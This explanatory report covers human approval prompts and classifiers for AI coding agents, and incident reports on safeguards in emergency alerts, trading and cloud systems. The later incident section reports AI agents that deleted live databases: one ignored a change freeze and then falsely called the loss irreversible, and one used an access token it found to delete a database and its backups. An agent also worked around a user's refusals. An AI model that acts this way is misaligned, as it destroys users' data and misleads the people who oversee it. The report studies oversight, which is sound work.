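Anthropic took the high approval rates as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, and built "auto mode" in response. In this mode the agent can read files and edit the user's project without asking. An AI classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

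Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan, then made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Most users thus went from confirming many actions to having a few blocked automatically. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

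### Why 97% approval may be reasonable

Suppose a share h of all requests is harmful, and a user rejects a share d of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones. The user's rejection rate is then h × d + (1 − h) × f. Very different users can have the same 3% rate, as in these invented cases of 1,000 requests each.

| User | Harmful requests | Harmful ones rejected | Harmless ones rejected | Approval rate |
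|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half, with some false alarms | 10 | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random, without reading | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |

If fewer than 3% of requests are harmful, a user who made no mistakes would approve more than 97%. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 agent actions taken through the company's public API appeared to be irreversible. Someone who rejected only those would have approved over 99%. However, an AI model classified the actions, and they are a different mix from the ones that trigger prompts in Claude Code.

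To tell careful users from careless ones, a researcher needs to estimate d and f separately. Independent judges could label a sample of real requests, both approved and rejected, or the researcher could plant requests known to be harmful. Records of which approved actions users later reversed would also help, though they have the same limits as the retract-and-reorder measure in hospitals. Response times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Half a second is too short to read a long command, but it may be enough for someone who has approved the same test script all morning.

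The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with every prompt bypassed. Some users in the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected had done the same to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

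### A planted dangerous command

In a more direct test, described in its August post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the displayed text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect because only the text had changed.

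The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943. The testers' catch rate was below the 20% that made a prompt worthwhile in the earlier invented example.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline similar to the one in Turan's model of a tiring reviewer. If they had stayed at 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still missed more than 870. Fatigue within the session therefore doesn't explain most of the misses, though earlier work may have already given testers a habit of approving.

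The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a company's database might do better. Anthropic also benefits commercially when people let its agent run for longer. But a catch rate of one in seven would have to rise a lot before manual approval could be called reliable.

The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the overall risk depends on how often each mode's sessions are flagged.

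### More trust, and more interruptions

People can supervise an agent without approving each action in advance. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

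The figures fit that account, but they do not show that individual users changed. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between the September sign-up date and the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it.

A high interruption rate also doesn't show that users are catching many errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they already had enough to carry on by themselves. Even a quick interruption can come too late to stop an action that takes a second and can't be undone. Watching the agent is therefore a better substitute for approving its actions when it is editing files under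 version control than when it is sending email.

### What practitioners report

Logs record people's decisions but not their reasons. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could choose more than one description of how they handled requests.

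| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Of the respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do, a high overall approval rate could be consistent with quite careful treatment of the few requests that matter. The planted-command experiment suggests that people do this less than they think, although it involved a different group of people.

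In the interviews, developers described pressure from deadlines as well as boredom. One developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

Refusals can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between rejecting a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

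The participants came from professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views about agents are probably overrepresented. Participants also probably underreported their own carelessness.

### Approvals that rest on a misunderstanding

Some people read a harmful request and approve it because they think it is fine. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which of their data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. In 5 of 20 questions, the assistant asked for data that the task did not need.

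Participants shared such data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary. The main difference was their understanding of the task. A user who believes that a hotel booking requires a passport number will approve the request however carefully they read it, so a break or a brighter warning would not help.

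Participants also chose "always share" more often for some kinds of data than others, selecting it for 55.6% of entertainment data and 22.2% of financial data. They withheld social security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task required them, but overshared vaguer items such as a workspace name 88.9% of the time. Each question carried a warning and the study began with questions about privacy, which may have made participants more cautious than people are in ordinary use.

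Wu and colleagues used these decisions to build a model that predicts a user's choices with 85.1% accuracy, so that an assistant could make them automatically. But 97% of the participants overshared at least once, and an assistant that accurately predicted their choices would repeat the oversharing. Salerno and colleagues raise a similar objection to systems that learn from past approvals, since a user who kept clicking "allow" may have been tired or in a hurry.

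*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of answer that the approval logs mix together. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved every action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance. The third group chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act when spending, sending, deleting or reading private information.

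The group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with roughly 60% for people who were asked to approve each action and 54% for the automated reviewer. All three let nearly all of the necessary actions through. People who answered every prompt therefore did distinguish overreaching requests from necessary ones, though far from perfectly.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, and the users did worse. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. If too many prompts were the main problem, the group with fewer should have made better decisions. But the conditions differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why the rules performed worse. Some users may also have been happy with an extra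 action that Yan counted as overreach.

Yan's participants blocked about four times as large a share of bad requests as Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, judged everyday actions instead of shell commands, and had practised on two examples of each kind of consequence. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### Browser warnings and hospital alerts

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in ordinary browsing. Users continued past about a tenth of the malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and a quarter of those in Chrome. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the figures were a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

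People evidently heed some warnings, even in the middle of another task. Certificate warnings often appear for harmless sites with a configuration error, so continuing is often the right choice. That does not explain the gap between the two browsers, which were warning about the same kind of problem. The gap may come from differences in the design of the warnings, their frequency or the browsers' users. Felt and colleagues later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning and reported in 2015 that many more people turned back, although the new version did not make the risk well understood.

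Hospital alerts have some of the highest recorded dismissal rates. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, and a 2020 review by Poly and colleagues found a similar range of 46% to 96%.

Researchers who study medication alerts have gone further than those who study AI agents by asking experts whether the overrides were justified. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts and that about 53% of the overrides were appropriate, so around one alert in four was overridden inappropriately. The same method would work for a sample of approved agent actions if the logs kept enough context for an expert to judge them.

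### Habituation over days and weeks

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) reports two experiments long enough to show whether attention to warnings recovers overnight or keeps falling, which a single session cannot show. In the first, participants looked at security warnings over a five-day working week while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and decided whether to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded fewer as the weeks passed.

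Some participants saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. Their attention fell less in the first experiment, and in the second they kept heeding most of the warnings for the full three weeks. A new appearance can make people look again, but it doesn't help them judge whether a hotel needs a passport number. It would probably help most with requests that anyone who reads them can see are dangerous, like the planted command.

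Repetition may matter more than the passage of time. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied alerts and reminders among primary-care clinicians and found that each additional reminder in a visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. The study found no decline over time in responses to a newly introduced alert, whereas in the Philadelphia trial responses to the near hard stop worsened over the months. The rise in experienced code reviewers' approvals of AI agents' work, described earlier, could reflect habituation, better code from the agents, or reviewers learning which changes are safe.

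### Responses proposed in 2026

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. They propose asking people only where human judgement is necessary, grouping related actions into one review, and planting known errors to see whether approvers catch them. A missed error could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. Their position paper does not test these proposals.

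Experiments with people have covered only some of the proposals.

| Response | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Ask about fewer actions | Prompts fell by 39% in the experiment by Yan, but users let more overreach through |
| Give most decisions to an automatic check | The classifier caught far more planted commands than testers did, according to Anthropic |
| Check at planned points in a task | People finished sooner in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which did not measure harm |
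| Plant known errors | Anthropic used one to measure attention, not to improve it |
| Change the prompt's appearance | People went on heeding phone warnings for longer |
| Rotate reviewers or require breaks | No published test with approvers of AI agents' actions appears to exist |

The catch rate for planted commands fell from 17% to 5%. If tiredness caused the whole decline, bringing in a fresh reviewer after every 50 prompts would return the rate to roughly 17%. Reviewers would still miss about five dangerous commands out of six, so rotation makes more sense for people who review well to begin with.

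Planted errors help identify those people, but scoring one person takes a lot of them. Suppose an employer plants 20 in a month. Someone whose true catch rate is 15% will catch three on average, but will quite often catch one or five, so the employer could not reliably tell that person from a colleague who catches 25%. Results for a whole team would be more reliable and raise fewer worries about surveillance. As in Anthropic's test, the planted request has to be harmless if someone approves it.

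The auto-mode tests don't show how well people answer the remaining prompts when an agent asks about fewer actions. A user who sees one prompt a day might read it closely, or might have lost track of what the agent is doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Another possibility is to put better information in the prompt, especially where harm builds up over several steps. An agent might read a customer list, compress it and upload the file, and each request could look routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four versions of an approval screen. Two versions contain the same facts, but one lists them by time and the other organises them around their combined consequences, so comparing the two isolates the effect of layout. The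 volunteers judged both legitimate and unsafe requests, so the researchers can tell whether a screen helps people recognise danger or only makes them refuse more often.

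## Incident reports in which a safeguard was missing, ignored or in the way

When a real command causes harm, investigators can sometimes reconstruct which safeguards the operator encountered and what each one did. But each report covers a single event and often relies on the responsible organisation's own account.

### A missile alert with one confirmation prompt

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the timeline that investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, compiled.

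The agency was running an unannounced drill at a change of shift. A supervisor phoned the incoming officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which did not belong in the script. Three officers heard the recording. The officer at the alert terminal later stated in writing that they had heard only "this is not a drill" and believed the threat was real.

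The officer picked the live missile alert from a menu that also contained the test alerts. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The supervisor starts the drill by phone |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert, the first sign in the room that it has gone out |
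| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no threat |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert system |
| 8:31 | An official begins to create the correction, after a call to the federal emergency agency |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out |

If the officer's statement is true, this was a mistake rather than a slip, and the officer meant to answer yes to the prompt. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so the investigators couldn't rule out that the officer knew it was a drill and chose the wrong menu item. The prompt would have been little help in that case either, because it had the same wording for tests and live alerts and didn't show the message again. The agency also ran an unusually large number of unannounced drills, so its officers had probably clicked yes to the same question many times.

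There was no support threshold for sending the alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Written Statement of Nicole McGinnis*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that a second officer's approval would have prevented it, because only the sender had misunderstood. That is likely but not certain, because a colleague who hears "it's real, sign this" has been primed before checking, like the nurse who hears the wrong weight. Here, though, the other officers had heard the recording themselves.

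The agency now requires two officers to validate every alert and every test. McGinnis recommended a second person only for alerts that affect a large share of the population, so that the second signature would not become routine. The rule also leaves people less time to find shelter. The Hawaii Department of Defense expects Pacific Command's warning about five minutes after a launch, and any wait for a second officer adds to that delay.

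Undo was the weakest of the safeguards. The four national phone carriers had passed the alert on within seconds. Cancelling it at 8:12 told broadcasting equipment and phone networks to stop repeating it, but could not remove it from phones or send an all-clear. The only remedy was a correcting message, and the agency had neither a template nor a procedure for one. It has since written a template, which should shorten the 18 minutes between the meeting and the correction. The 15 minutes between the cancellation and the meeting were a procedural delay, because the drill's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert.

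The agency also added a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds of an error. It would not have helped much that day, because the first sign of the error was the alert arriving on the officer's phone. A login also delayed the correction. Hawaii's governor did not retweet the agency's denial until 8:24 because, he said, he did not know his Twitter password.

### 711 warnings in one window

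A trader at Citigroup in London received many warnings about an order on 2 May 2022, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial markets regulator. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket worth $444 billion.

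The trader then checked the order's size in a field that normally shows its value. A data feed was down and the software had replaced the index price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, 65 were hard blocks. The rest were soft warnings, and one button overrode all of them. The most important warning should have been the one about the basket's total value, but without the data feed it showed only that the software could not find the total. The trader clicked the override without reading the whole list.

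A second window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. The trader clicked OK. This window showed the right information in a short table, so poor design explains the first click better than the second. The trader had just dismissed hundreds of warnings, which may have made the second click easier.

| Stage | Orders still active | Value |
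|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| After the hard blocks | 291 | $196bn |
| After the trading system rejected seven orders | 284 | $189bn |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | – | $1.4bn |

Hard blocks accounted for most of what was stopped before trading began. They capped the order for each stock at $2 billion and 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. London had no hard cap on the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error.

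A cap of $4 billion is about 69 times the intended trade, so it would rarely block normal business, but it would have caught this slip. Typing an amount of money into the quantity field multiplies the order by about 7,684, so the cap would block the same error on any intended trade above roughly $520,000. Limits of this kind work well against slips that multiply an order by thousands. They would not catch a trader who sells $60 million instead of $58 million, but that mistake costs much less.

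The teams that should have noticed the error provided no protection. The desk that normally watched such orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trade because of staff leave. The second desk did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team did not email about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

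The trader discovered the error alone at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing bet in the wrong direction, and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. Only about 0.7% of the $189 billion had sold by then, partly because automatic controls had suspended many orders and partly because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day. The spreading served as a grace period, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Cancelling could not reverse the sales already made. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, the bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

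Citigroup added the $4 billion cap in London within two weeks and cut the cap on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower cap alone would not have been enough, since 349 orders of just under $250 million total about $87 billion.

The bank also tightened a control that suspends trading in a stock when its price moves too far. It had raised the trigger from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. People come under pressure to loosen a limit that blocks too many good orders. The FCA found that the original 5% trigger would have suspended more of the erroneous orders.

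### An order limit that cost $2.7 million

Four years earlier, a size cap had caused a loss at the same bank. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted to move its shares from a competitor to Citigroup in May 2018. This required Citigroup to place offsetting buy and sell orders for the shares on a European exchange at the day's closing price. In one of the three stocks, the client held 3,516,027 shares, about one and a half times the average daily trading volume.

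Citigroup's software did not check orders against the exchange's limit of €20 million per order, so the exchange rejected both the purchase and the sale. Staff on the monitoring desk saw only the rejected purchase. They did not know that it was half of a pair, because the trader had not told them and their screen did not link related orders. They split the purchase into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares and resubmitted it. Only the first order reached the closing auction in time. Nobody on the desk noticed until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale.

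Citigroup bought 2,000,000 shares with no price limit and no matching sale. This pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's limit worked as its rule required, but it applied to each order separately and blocked a combination that would have been nearly harmless to the market. If it had blocked both halves permanently, the client's transfer would have been late, but the bank would not have held an unmatched purchase. The loss came from a hurried workaround that completed only half of the job before a deadline. Splitting the order in two was enough to get the first part past the limit.

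Afterwards Citigroup changed its software to check orders against each exchange's limits before sending them, which removes the delay. It also began requiring a senior manager's approval for orders at any price, which is a two-person threshold. A manager could have noticed the danger of the purchase with no price limit, but the approval would also have added a step just before an auction closed.

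### One mistyped command at Amazon

The tool behind Amazon's storage outage of 28 February 2017 did not have a low enough limit on how much one command could do. According to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, engineers were investigating a slow billing system for S3, which stores files for other companies' websites and software. At 9:37 a.m. an authorised engineer, following an established procedure, ran a command to remove a few servers. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed many more.

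Those servers supported two other parts of S3. One tracked the location of every file, so no customer in that region could retrieve or save files without it. The other assigned space to new files. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a complete restart. Customers could read files again from 12:26 p.m., and the service was working normally at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command.

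Amazon could in principle reverse the removal, since adding and removing servers was routine. But it had not fully restarted either part in its larger regions for years. S3 had grown enormously since then, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than the engineers expected. In the terms of *Can You Undo It?*, they had permission to restore the system but no recently tested way to do it quickly. For the first two hours they also could not update the public page that reports service problems, because its control panel depended on S3.

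Amazon's summary mentions neither a confirmation prompt nor a second approver. Amazon slowed the tool down and made it refuse to take any part of the system below its minimum capacity. These limits work even if nobody notices a wrong input, whereas a second approver would have had to notice it to help. Amazon also began checking its other tools for similar gaps and brought forward work to divide S3 into smaller parts that restart faster.

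The floor blocks a command that would cause an outage, whether the engineer mistyped a number or misunderstood the system. The slower pace gives engineers time to stop a removal that stays above the floor but is still wrong. A fixed floor could also block a good command, for instance if engineers had to take many faulty servers out of service at once. Amazon's summary doesn't describe an exception for that.

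### AI agents that deleted live databases

The Amazon engineer meant to run the command but got an input wrong, whereas AI agents have run destructive commands that nobody requested, including some that their users had tried to forbid in writing. In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. SaaStr says it had declared a freeze on changes and repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

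The freeze was only a request, since Replit had no setting to enforce it. The agent also worked on live data, because the app used one database for both development and production. SaaStr describes no approval step between the agent's decision and the deletion.

Replit's agent told the user that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's own guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes. SaaStr says it recovered the data, but that the agent's claim nearly stopped it from doing so. An agent's claim that its own error is irreversible is therefore a poor reason to give up on recovery.

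Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and according to SFist (2025) the company announced that it would separate development databases from live ones. SaaStr lists other changes, including a planning-only mode for the agent, one-click restoration and agent access to Replit's documentation. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the loss but that a true freeze on changes is still impossible to enforce. Replit now offers a separate way to restore live databases to an earlier moment, with seven days of history on one of its paid plans (*Data recovery*).

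The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. An agent in the coding program Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds (Business Today, *It took 9 seconds*, 2026). According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect a car.

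Crane complained that nothing had asked for confirmation. The agent had a written rule against destructive commands, but no software enforced it. The rule, as the agent later quoted it, named Git commands, so even strict enforcement might not have covered a command to a hosting company.

Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that a volume deleted from the company's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the same deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. The token also gave access to everything in the account, although Railway offered narrower ones. The command removed the backups from view, so they seemed to be gone, but Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster, and it recovered the database.

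A week later Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for deletions by programs. Another customer had already lost a volume through the same kind of command on 13 April, and a Railway employee had answered in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The company changed the rule only after the PocketOS case had attracted wide attention.

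The new 48-hour window has confused at least one user. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon told Railway that a deleted volume still appeared in the list during that time, so the command seemed to have failed and meirelon kept sending it. Meirelon suggested a message saying that the deletion was queued. Operators in the four-collective experiment may have repeated "abandon" for a similar reason.

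Both companies got their data back, but some victims have not. According to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and backups restored only part of the data. The accounts by Replit's customer and by Railway come from parties with an interest in how the story looks. But they and the 290 misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected agree that a written instruction to an agent does not limit what it can do.

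### The commands that safeguards stopped

Every case here became public because something went wrong, so the cases give a distorted picture of how well safeguards work. Suppose 100 harmful commands a year reach a confirmation prompt and operators cancel 90 of them. Investigators will find ten accidents, and in all ten the operator will have clicked yes. If operators had cancelled none, there would be 100 accidents, but the prompt would look equally useless in the reports because the operator would again have clicked yes every time.

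It is hard to know how often a confirmation prompt like Hawaii's stops a mistaken alert. Fowlkes (2018), in *Written Statement of Lisa M. Fowlkes*, told Congress that US authorities had sent more than 35,000 emergency alerts to phones in five years, over 33,000 of them from the National Weather Service. That total includes only alerts that were sent, so it doesn't show how many times an official chose the wrong alert, read "Are you sure" and went back.

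The Citigroup notices describe in unusual detail what the hard blocks stopped, $248 billion of orders, but only because the rest of the basket went through. If the New York desk's cap had cancelled a similar basket at any time since 2013, no shares would have traded and regulators would have had no accident to investigate.

Companies could publish how many commands their safeguards block, but those counts wouldn't mean much unless someone separated the correct blocks from the mistaken ones. Otherwise, the exchange's rejection of the paired trade in 2018 would count as a success, even though the orders were good.
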